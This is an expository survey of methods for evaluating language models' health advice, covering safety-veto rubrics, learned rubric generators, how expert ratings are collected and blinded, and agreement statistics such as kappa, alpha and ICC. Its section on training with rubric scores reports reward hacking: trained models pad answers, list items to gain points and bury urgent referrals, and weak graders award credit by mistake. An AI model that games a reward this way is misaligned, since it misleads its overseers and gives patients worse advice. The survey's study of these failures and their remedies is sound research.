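Ruíz Núñez (2026) proposes a framework for this kind of advice in which good performance on one dimension can't make up for poor performance on another. Raters judge clinical and nutritional safety separately from communication, transparency and other qualities. They also look for critical safety flags, and a reply with one fails however well it does elsewhere. Ruíz Núñez leaves the detailed rubric and its validation to future work.

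Zhao and colleagues already use a veto, which they call a safety gate:

item score = points earned / points available, or 0 if the answer contains any listed safety-critical error

Such errors include changing a patient's test results, misusing a threshold, and treating a test that nobody performed as if it had a result. An answer with any such error scores zero on that item, even if it meets every other criterion.

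A veto has drawbacks. If a grader wrongly reports an error, a good answer loses all its points instead of a few. A nearly perfect answer with one serious mistake gets the same zero as an answer that is dangerous throughout. The veto also only applies to errors that someone thought to list. The ten models avoided most of the listed errors, with an average safety score of 0.976, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the answers safe for clinical use. They report the safety score separately from the scores for clinical reasoning (0.543) and evidence-based decisions (0.236). A developer who saw only an average of the three would not know which one to improve.

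### Learning criteria from preferences

Experts can choose the better of two reports much faster than they can write a list of criteria. Lv and colleagues used such choices to train a model that writes the criteria. They collected 5,651 pairwise comparisons of research reports from 16 experts, with at least three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair preferred the same report 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.428, a moderate level.

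During training, the rubric generator reads a question and writes several weighted criteria for it. A second model scores both reports on each criterion from 1 to 10 and calculates a weighted average for each report. The generator gets a reward if the report that most experts preferred comes out ahead, and a penalty if it doesn't. It also gets a smaller reward when another model finds the criteria coherent, relevant and broad enough. Lv and colleagues then tested the generator on pairs it hadn't seen:

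| Method | Share of pairs in which it matched the experts |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Overall score from GPT-5, without a rubric | 60.3% |
| Question-specific rubric written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubric from the trained generator | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than a coin toss. Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the reports in a pair were close in quality, and a general scale would probably do better at telling a good report from a bad one. More surprisingly, GPT-5 did hardly better with a question-specific rubric than with an overall score. Splitting a grade into criteria may therefore achieve little unless the criteria reflect what experts care about. (The test set had about 565 pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly four points.)

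Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any such method. The limit is rough because the generator has to match the majority vote of three experts, which is less erratic than a single expert's choice.

Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria also produce many ties between answers of similar quality. Any answer that makes the four sea ice points without a fault scores 1, however clumsy its explanation. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces ties by using the grader's confidence. Each criterion counts as the probability the grading model gives "met" minus the probability it gives "not met", so 95% and 5% give 0.90, while 60% and 40% give 0.20. This produces finer scores, but low confidence can result from an unclear criterion as well as a weak answer. Jiang and colleagues train the rubric writer and the grader in turns, so that each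 adapts to the other, again using people's choices between pairs of answers.

### Reusable criteria

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced thousands of question-specific criteria to 29 reusable ones, whereas a rubric generator writes a new list for every question. They started with physicians' criteria from HealthBench for tasks involving health data, such as summarizing a patient's records. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups. For example, a criterion against inventing a laboratory result and one for describing a patient's symptoms accurately would both fall under the general principle that an answer should stay faithful to the available evidence. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments, about a tenth of the total, and found 95% agreement.

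Not all 29 criteria suit every question. For example, a rule about the structure of clinical notes is irrelevant to someone asking what caused a rash. A language model therefore rates how relevant each criterion is to the question, and only the most relevant ones count. When Yang and colleagues added the criteria to the models' instructions as guidance, using only the selected criteria instead of all 29 raised GPT-5's score on the health data tasks from 0.486 to 0.597, and the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.051 to 0.345.

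Yang and colleagues also trained models with the 29 selected criteria as a reward. They graded the answers with criteria that physicians had written for each question, which is a fairer test than reusing the 29. These models did better than models trained with general scales or with criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each question, and almost as well as models trained with the physicians' criteria. The 29 criteria summarize the same kind of list that the graders used, which partly explains their success on the health data tasks. But training with them also gave the best results on a separate Chinese benchmark with a different rubric.

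### Training on rubric scores

When developers use rubric scores as a reward, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lv and colleagues trained a deep research system this way. Its overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3 with rubrics from their generator, but only to 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5.

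However, models trained on a rubric also often learn to exploit any gap between the rubric and good answers, a problem known as reward hacking. In the earlier development of KMed-31B, for example, rewarding the sum of the criteria scores doubled the length of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes: graders that give points by mistake, and rubrics that leave out something important.

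To study the first cause, they trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, which is a good reason for each criterion to test only one thing.

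Better grading didn't solve the second problem. The three strong models compared answers from before and after training with the better grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't have it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the points in these rubrics were for including something. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each training setup only once.

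*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that models can score higher on a rubric while giving worse answers, in large part because the rubric adds up points. After training on medical rubrics, the small model Qwen3-4B met more of HealthBench's detailed criteria, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. When told "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the criteria physicians had set for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

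A test on the untrained model's answers showed why this strategy works. Naming one more specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't improve their score for the main decision, so length alone didn't explain that score.

The proposed remedy sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. With this reward, the score for the main decision was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the detailed criteria rose further, to 35.0. The main decision was still much worse than before training. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of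 the loss, so the way points add up is part of the problem, but probably not most of it.

The damage also varies by subject. Two model graders compared answers from before and after ordinary rubric training. For creative and other writing, they preferred the trained model's work almost every time, but in medicine both preferred the model from before rubric training. This may be because an extra paragraph seldom ruins a story, but in a medical answer it can hide urgent advice, such as to call an ambulance.

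Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training starts. To detect gaming, *Rubric Dropout* scores the same answers with the training grader and a stronger one from another model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. The gap exposes points a grader gives by mistake, but if the graders use the same incomplete rubric, they can both give a bad answer a high score. Detecting this requires criteria not used in training, or a judge who hasn't seen the rubric.

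## How expert ratings are collected

To score answers to specialist questions against a rubric, researchers usually have experts read dozens or hundreds of answers. The scores depend partly on how researchers recruit and instruct the experts, and on what the experts can see.

### Who counts as an expert

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and 22 studies used only one or two raters.

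Researchers set different minimums for expertise. The surgeons who rated answers about knee replacements in *Four general‐purpose large language models* had more than five years' experience. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a comparison of summaries about knee rehabilitation, defines an expert as someone with more than 15 years' clinical experience and a record of research on knee injuries.

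An experienced rater may not know the setting a question comes from. For example, a doctor with 20 years in a Boston hospital may not know which tests a rural clinic in Kenya can run. The six raters in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* were therefore family physicians who had practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years. One of the 11 qualities they scored was whether an answer took local culture and resources into account.

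Experts in a subject don't necessarily know how readers will respond to an answer. A physicist can confirm that sea ice answer B is correct, but a pupil is a better judge of whether it is clear. In their review, Yang and colleagues found clinicians judging whether patients would understand an answer or find it empathetic. Such ratings call for caution, because patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated in Tan and colleagues' trial.

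Many raters belong to the research team. They cost little and know the rubric well, but they may want the system to succeed. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes tests of a chatbot that asks patients about problems such as unstable housing or lack of food. All three raters had taken part in discussions about its development. However, the team excluded one colleague, a co-founder of the company that intends to deploy the chatbot, from the rating and plans to use outside raters later.

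Hiring strangers avoids this conflict but makes it harder to verify their expertise. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) recruited six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork and paid them $25 an hour. The researchers checked credentials as far as they could, but acknowledge that some could still be outdated or false. They also ran two pilot rounds in which candidates had to justify ratings that differed widely from the others'.

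### Instructions, blinding and order

Raters usually work from a codebook, which defines each dimension, explains what the scores mean and gives examples. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists rated 90 answers about human papillomavirus infection on a scale from 1 to 5, with a description for each point.

Such descriptions make a 3 easier to distinguish from a 4, but they can also mix two dimensions. In that codebook, an accuracy score of 4 means "Generally correct with only minor omissions." A rater who followed it literally could take an accuracy point off sea ice answer A for its omission, although everything in A is true. The omission would then lower both its accuracy and completeness scores.

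A practice round can reveal such problems before they affect the results. The Kenyan physicians reviewed the rubric together and discussed unclear ratings online before starting the full set. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave three specialists a training session and a manual with sample answers. The specialists then rated 120 answers about this rare disease of the nervous system without talking to each other. If raters confer during the main round, one persuasive colleague can sway the others' scores.

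Researchers also need to hide which system wrote each answer, since a rater who expects little from a chatbot may judge its answers more harshly. This is called blinding. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies. Only 41 explicitly reported blind ratings, while 20 reported that raters knew the source and 80 gave no information about blinding.

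Graders may still recognize a model after its name is removed. In GDPval, they could have recognized some models by habits such as writing in the first person. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of answers about bone stress injuries, also removed each model's typical opening and closing phrases, left out the reference lists and put all answers into the same format.

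Such editing hides the source better but also changes what the raters judge. Sea ice answer C would lose its "Great question!" and possibly its closing summary, so it would look more concise than the answer a reader receives. Raters also can't assess references that the editing removed. One solution is to have raters judge content from the edited copies and presentation from the original answers.

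The order of the answers matters because raters get tired, and because a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one. Li and colleagues gave each specialist the answers in a different random order. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions but kept the three answers to each question together, so the physicians didn't have to keep switching topics. But this also made the three answers easy to compare, so a short answer may have looked thinner than it would have on its own.

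Some raters are stricter than others, so if each graded a different system, the system with the strictest rater would be at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues avoided this by having every specialist rate every answer. Bologna and colleagues divided the questions between two groups of three physicians, but each physician rated all three systems' answers to each assigned question, so a strict physician lowered the scores of all three systems.

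### Scales, checklists and comparisons

The most common rating format is the Likert scale, an ordered scale that typically runs from 1 to 5. In Yang and colleagues' review, 24 of the 71 studies used a five-point version, and others used scales with between 3 and 12 points. With a scale, raters can distinguish sea ice answer C, which digresses badly, from an answer with only one stray sentence. But raters often disagree about neighbouring scores. Bologna and colleagues merged their five points into three before calculating agreement, because the finer distinctions had added variation but no information.

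With met/not-met criteria, raters decide only whether something is good enough, not how good it is. The team behind the social needs chatbot used ten such criteria, each with a box for comments, to rate 27 simulated conversations. The raters almost always judged that the chatbot had understood the patient's circumstances correctly, but they agreed on safety no more often than expected by chance. They evidently had different ideas of what safety meant, which a yes-or-no format can't fix. Their comments helped the team narrow the criterion to recognizing physical and mental health emergencies.

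In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two answers without needing an absolute standard. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends structured comparisons of this kind as one method for evaluating health advice chatbots. They suit a developer choosing which of two chatbot versions to release. But if both answers are dangerous, one is still chosen as better, and the choice doesn't show whether the rater valued that answer's brevity or the clear verdict at its start.

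Comparing many systems in pairs also takes more judgments than rating each answer separately. Li and colleagues tested six models on 20 questions, so each specialist rated 120 answers. Comparing every pair of models on every question would have taken 300 choices. Researchers can instead compare a sample of pairs and estimate the rest statistically, but each result then depends on fewer judgments.

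A developer who wants to know what to fix will learn most from met/not-met criteria with comments. Scales are better for qualities that vary by degree, such as clarity, as long as the codebook describes each point. A study can also combine formats, for example by asking raters to choose the better answer and then score both.

### Whole answers or single sentences

A rater can also judge an answer as a whole or one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 questions that patients had sent to an online health service. Each question had an answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. The models' instructions limited each answer to 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer in the collection the questions came from.

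The six physicians rated these 300 answers on three dimensions: whether the answer was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated risks. They used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". In the whole-answer format, they gave each answer one rating per dimension. In the sentence format, the researchers highlighted six randomly chosen sentences from each answer, one at a time, and the physicians rated each sentence in the context of the full text. The physicians alternated between the formats in batches so that practice or fatigue wouldn't consistently favour one of them.

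The following table shows how well the physicians agreed, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance:

| Dimension | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The sentence results are ranges because Bologna and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways. They compared physicians' ratings of individual sentences, and they also combined each physician's ratings into a verdict on the whole answer and compared those verdicts. An answer counted as incorrect if the physician rated any of its sentences incorrect.

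Physicians probably agree more on correctness than on relevance because they can often check a factual claim without looking far beyond its sentence. Relevance depends more on the surrounding text. In sea ice answer C, the sentence "Sea ice is mostly fresh water, and fresh water is less dense than salt water" looks like background on its own, but the next sentence's explanation of why the level rises depends on it. One rater might consider it relevant for that reason, while another might judge that it doesn't answer the question.

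Communication of risks is even harder to rate, because raters have to notice what is missing, such as a warning about pregnancy in an answer about a drug. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, so that raters would answer a series of yes-or-no questions instead of searching for omissions.

Physicians took an average of 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. At $25 an hour, with three physicians per answer, rating all 300 answers costs about $2,900 by sentence and $1,500 as a whole. The physicians found rating sentences harder and more mentally demanding, and they were no more confident in those ratings, but they felt slightly more successful and less frustrated.

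To reduce rating time, Bologna and colleagues checked how much the results would change if physicians had rated only three sentences per answer instead of six. The three-sentence ratings correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the six-sentence ratings, and the time fell to about that of whole-answer ratings. Some correlation was inevitable because the three sentences were among the six.

Rating three sentences from each answer can be enough to compare systems over many answers, but not to approve a single answer. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three sentences misses it in five cases out of eight, and a sample of six misses it in a quarter of cases.

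Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the answer as a whole. They also gave the codebooks to GPT-4o, which agreed with the physicians on these two dimensions about as much as the physicians agreed with each other. The recommendation should carry over to other factual subjects, although the study used only six raters, two older models and questions about primary care.

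### What distorts ratings

The rating format also changed which answers scored highest for correctness. When the physicians rated whole answers, those written by other physicians averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama 3.1. When they rated single sentences, the other physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama 3.1's 0.93.

Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook longer answers for more correct ones. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. But Llama's answers were much longer than GPT-4's and scored almost the same in the whole-answer format, so length can't be the only reason. The raters may also have preferred the models' style, or marked down the physicians' answers for what they left out.

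Length is even harder to separate from completeness. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen-3.5-plus had the best completeness scores and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,126 Chinese characters, more than twice the length of Claude's. Li and colleagues warn that length may have influenced the completeness scores. But a longer answer can actually be more complete, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong.

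A cleaner experiment would give some raters an answer and others a padded version with the same facts. Any rise in the completeness score would then be a mistake. Ghafari and colleagues' padded answers would work for this, but their raters scored only conciseness. Researchers can also prevent large differences in length, as in the knee rehabilitation study, where every summary had 300 words. They can't do this if length is part of what they want to measure.

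Formatting can influence raters in a similar way. In GDPval, better layout probably helped raise GPT-5's win rate, but the experiment also changed other things. To isolate the effect of formatting, researchers would have to show raters the same text with and without headings and bullet points. The usual safeguard is to give all answers the same format. When layout helps the reader, for example by making a list of warning signs stand out, raters should score it separately.

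A confident tone can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. The caregivers put off by a routine disclaimer and the Bangalore participants who trusted directive advice were laypeople. Experts may be less easily swayed in their own field, but few know every detail covered in a set of 300 answers. A codebook can reduce this effect by including calibration in the rating. Bologna and colleagues' definition of correctness, for instance, includes whether an answer's certainty matches the state of medical knowledge, so an answer that presents a guess as a fact should lose points.

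The halo effect occurs when one good quality raises a rater's scores for others. In an experiment in Bangalore, approval of a prescription seems to have made a chatbot look smarter or more empathetic, though the experiment didn't measure how much such impressions would change numerical scores.

Long rating forms probably make the halo effect worse. The knee surgeons each scored 80 answers on 13 dimensions, for a total of 1,040 scores per surgeon, and a rater who fills in 13 boxes in a row can easily let a general impression decide most of them. Researchers could have raters score all answers for accuracy first and return to them later for clarity, or assign the two dimensions to different people. Similar scores across dimensions don't prove a halo effect, however, because a careful writer often produces answers that are both accurate and clear.

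### A ten-item form for clinicians

Most research teams write their own rating forms, which makes their results hard to compare. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (October 2026) presents a form meant for many kinds of health content, including text, images and video. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues based the first draft on 69 publications, especially OpenAI's HealthBench, and revised it in three rounds with 23 experts.

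The draft had six broad categories and a continuous scale from −10 to +10. The experts split the categories because some combined several qualities, such as completeness and safety. The final form has ten items: accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions, and avoiding coercion. Raters choose one of four levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The experts removed the neutral option so that raters must either agree or disagree, but added "not applicable" for items that don't fit the task, such as referencing in a letter between doctors.

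Before scoring, a rater imagines what an expert would have written for the same reader. The rater then starts each item at "strongly disagree" and moves up until the answer violates a condition of the next level, so the most serious weakness determines the item's score. For example, nine correct statements can't raise the accuracy score of an answer that also contains one dangerous mistake. The rater scores each item separately, so that answer can still score well on other items.

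Fifteen clinicians tried the form on 250 pieces of content. These included replies to health questions on Reddit, medical images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters from cancer specialists to family doctors. The clinicians gave 9,600 ratings and wrote more than 4,000 comments. Two raters chose exactly the same option in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues counted only whether raters broadly agreed or disagreed with an item, the figure rose to between 59% and 80%.

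Raters may disagree partly because each imagines a different expert answer. Eight of the 15 clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could imagine one well. A written list of required points for each question would reduce the variation but make the form much less convenient.

Blinding was also incomplete. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't tell the raters which model had produced an answer, but they kept the original formatting and links. This let the raters judge references and presentation as a user would see them, but it left clues to the source. This was especially true in the Reddit task, which mixed chatbots' answers with replies from accounts that Reddit had marked as belonging to physicians.

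The form is too coarse to measure conciseness, which it treats as one part of clear communication, along with structure and vocabulary. In the Reddit task, raters commented on irrelevant or overly wordy content 35 times, almost as often as on factual errors (40 times). The form also has no separate item for depth. A team that wants to measure either quality would have to add an item for it, and 12 of the 15 clinicians saw value in optional extra items for some projects.

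All 15 said they would use the form again or recommend it, seven of them with minor changes. That is encouraging, but all of them were investigators in the study. Clinicians with no part in the project would judge the form more independently.

### QUEST and CHART

Raters can follow OMNI to score an answer, but researchers also have to decide how many answers and raters they need. Tam and colleagues turned their review into a general procedure called QUEST, named after the five groups of qualities it covers: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence.

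They recommend at least 130 answers for applications that support clinical decisions or answer patients' questions, and suggest 100 for others, such as medical education. They advise six raters for clinical uses and four for education and research. Their worked example, about summarizing emergency notes, has seven. Earlier studies often had far fewer raters and answers. The median for studies of clinical decision support was two raters and 22 answers.

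The recommended sample sizes come from the upper range of earlier studies, not from a calculation of how many answers a study needs to detect a given difference. They are sensible starting points, but 130 answers may be too few to tell two good systems apart or to find a rare, dangerous error. If an error occurs in one answer out of 200, a random sample of 130 will miss it about half the time.

Under QUEST, researchers train the raters, have them score answers, and check how well they agree. If agreement is too low, an expert panel helps resolve the differences, the researchers revise the guidelines and retrain the raters, and the process repeats. Tam and colleagues suggest a kappa of 0.7 as a possible target. The researchers calculate the mean or median score for each dimension only after agreement is high enough.

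Repeating rounds of scoring and discussion until raters agree can hide legitimate differences of opinion. If two physicians change their scores after a discussion and now agree, that doesn't show that other physicians would agree with them. Tam and colleagues give a worked example that reduces this risk, in which raters receive two hours of training, score a first batch of ten outputs and discuss their differences, and the team then updates the guidelines before the final evaluation. Also publishing the scores from before the discussion lets readers see how much the discussion changed them.

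CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, lists what researchers should report in studies of chatbot health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues describe its development in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025). They first reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. Then 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, rated the proposed items in two rounds, and a panel of 48 settled the final list. Six journals published CHART simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research.

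Its checklist has 12 main items. Authors should define the standard they used to judge the answers, explain how they chose the sample size, and publish the prompts and all the chatbot's responses. They should also state how many people evaluated the answers, what qualified them, whether patients took part, and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. The checklist has no separate items for evaluator training or agreement between evaluators, so authors have to cover these in their general description of the evaluation.

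Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is a guideline for reporting, not a tool for judging a study's quality. Researchers could use a single rater, tell that rater which chatbot wrote each answer, and still satisfy those checklist items by reporting both facts. Reporting them would at least let readers decide how much weight to give the scores.

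## How agreement between raters is checked

Researchers usually average the scores of several raters, but an average can hide how far apart the raters were. If one physician gives an answer a 5 for completeness and another gives it a 2, the average of 3.5 matches neither opinion. Agreement statistics measure how often raters differ, or by how much, across a set of answers. Several are in common use, and the same ratings can show high agreement on one and almost none on another.

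### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers that raters scored identically. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. If two teachers each tossed a coin to decide whether an answer about sea ice was good enough for class, they would agree about half the time.

Kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then:

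κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. For example, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on Lv and colleagues' research reports, and chance would give about 50%, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428.

Chance agreement rises when one category is much more common than the others. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three language models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed in 80% of cases, but they called most criteria normative, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43. The research reports had the same kappa, although their percent agreement was almost nine points lower.

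Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa does so for three or more. Both treat ratings of 4 and 5 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so on a five-point scale a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap.

### Missing ratings and numerical scores

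Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every answer, which busy experts can't always provide. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three medical experts rate 59 answers to questions from pregnant women in India. Eighteen answers received three ratings, 25 received two, and 16 received one. The researchers therefore calculated a weighted kappa for each pair of experts on the answers both had rated, then averaged the results, giving more weight to pairs with more answers in common.

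Krippendorff's alpha copes with such gaps directly. It compares the disagreement among raters, Do, with the disagreement expected by chance, De:

α = 1 − Do / De

Alpha works for any number of raters. It also works for both categories and ordered scales, because researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. Mohsin (2025) chose alpha for these reasons in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, a study in which five annotators could skip ratings.

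The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers and splits their variance into three parts:

ICC = A / (A + R + E)

A is the variance that comes from real differences between answers, R is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the remaining variance. Suppose a teacher scores three answers about sea ice 4, 5 and 2 for conciseness, and a stricter colleague gives each one point less. The answers account for a variance of 2.33 and the raters for 0.5, so the ICC is 2.33 / (2.33 + 0.5), or 0.82. Now suppose the same teachers score three good answers, one giving 5, 5 and 4 and the other 4, 4 and 3. They still differ by one point on each answer, but the ICC falls to 0.40 because the answers differ less from each other.

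This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures only consistency and leaves out R, so it would be 1 in both examples. A study that compares raters' rankings can use the consistency version, but one that relies on the actual scores, for instance to decide which answers pass, needs absolute agreement.

| Statistic | Raters | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two or more | Any, with no correction for chance |
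| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories, such as met or not met |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scales |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number for each answer | Categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Categories, ordered scales or numbers |
| ICC | Two or more | Scores treated as numbers |

Many studies describe agreement in words, and the choice of word depends on the statistic. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual conventions, under which an ICC below 0.50 is poor and one between 0.75 and 0.90 is good, while a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial. A value of 0.45 is therefore "moderate" as a kappa but "poor" as an ICC, even though a quadratically weighted kappa and an ICC for absolute agreement are usually almost equal. In Zhang and colleagues'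 results, the two match to two decimal places on all six dimensions.

### When nearly every answer is good

Kappa can be low even though raters hardly ever disagree. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into good and bad, agree on 90 of them, and split the other 10 evenly, so that each rater alone calls five of these bad. Kappa then depends on what the 90 answers were:

| The 90 answers they agree on | Expected agreement | Kappa | Randolph's kappa |
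|---|---|---|---|
| 45 good, 45 bad | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90 good, 0 bad | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.8 |

In the second case, each rater calls 95 of the 100 answers good. By chance, both would say "good" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the answers and "bad" for 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.9 is slightly lower, so kappa is negative. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

Randolph's kappa avoids this problem by setting chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, here 0.5, regardless of how often raters use each category. But the ordinary kappa of −0.05 reflects a serious disagreement that Randolph's 0.8 obscures. Each rater marked five answers as bad, and they did not agree on any of them. This matters to a hospital that wants to catch bad answers, because these raters can't confirm each other's findings. Two raters who marked every answer good without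 reading it would even get a Randolph's kappa of 1. Publishing the counts along with the statistic lets readers see both the high overall agreement and the lack of agreement on bad answers.

Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, ran into the prevalence problem when they tested an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. Three physicians judged whether each of 250 responses was correct, and all three agreed on 245 of them (98%), but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.609. That figure implies that only about 13 of the physicians' 750 verdicts were "incorrect", so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 97% between any two physicians. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from 0.18 to 0.86, because agreement above chance depends on a handful of responses.

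Alpha has the same weakness. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a 2026 study of chatbots' replies over many days, four raters judged how far each model had come in recognizing the problem. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour changed over time, but below zero for four models that never left the lowest stage, even though the raters agreed most about those four.

### One rater or the average of several

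When several people rate the same answers, their random errors partly cancel out, so their average is more reliable than any one person's score. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The physicians in Haider and colleagues' study also rated completeness on a five-point scale. The ICC was 0.643 for one physician, so for the average of three the formula gives 3 × 0.643 / (1 + 2 × 0.643), or 0.844, which is the figure they report. The 0.844 applies to their results because those average three physicians' scores, but a clinic that planned to have one physician check the assistant's answers should expect 0.643.

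Some studies report only the ICC for the raters' average. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) had three oral surgeons rate 900 answers about a German cancer guideline. The ICC for the surgeons' average was 0.959 for accuracy, 0.968 for comprehensiveness and 0.737 for clarity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these correspond to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.48 for a single surgeon. A single surgeon's scores are therefore nearly as dependable as the average for accuracy, but much less so for clarity.

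The average of many raters' scores can be reliable even when individual raters agree poorly. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes a test of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of five qualities, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert's ratings but between 0.79 and 0.84 for the experts' average. Each session had only 8 to 10 raters, for which the Spearman-Brown formula gives an ICC of 0.67 to 0.78 for the average. The published figures would require about 15 raters. The paper says its ICCs for the average aren't direct estimates, because different experts rated different sessions.

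The formula can also help in planning a study. If a pilot finds a single-rater reliability of 0.25, the team will need 12 raters for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the pilot finds 0.643, the team will need three. Most of the panels in Yang and colleagues' review had five members or fewer, which is enough for a well-defined dimension but too few for a vague one.

### Why agreement varies by dimension

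Raters often agree less about how an answer communicates than about what it contains. In the maternal health study, weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well an answer fitted the local context, and 0.14 for communication. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, had two reviewers check 100 answers against British public health guidance, and agreement was highest for completeness and lowest for clarity. The table compares these two studies with three others:

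| Study | Statistic | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity or communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, maternal health | Weighted kappa | 0.45 | not comparable | 0.14 |
| Feldman and colleagues, public health | Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Vollmer and colleagues, cancer guideline | ICC for one rater, calculated | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
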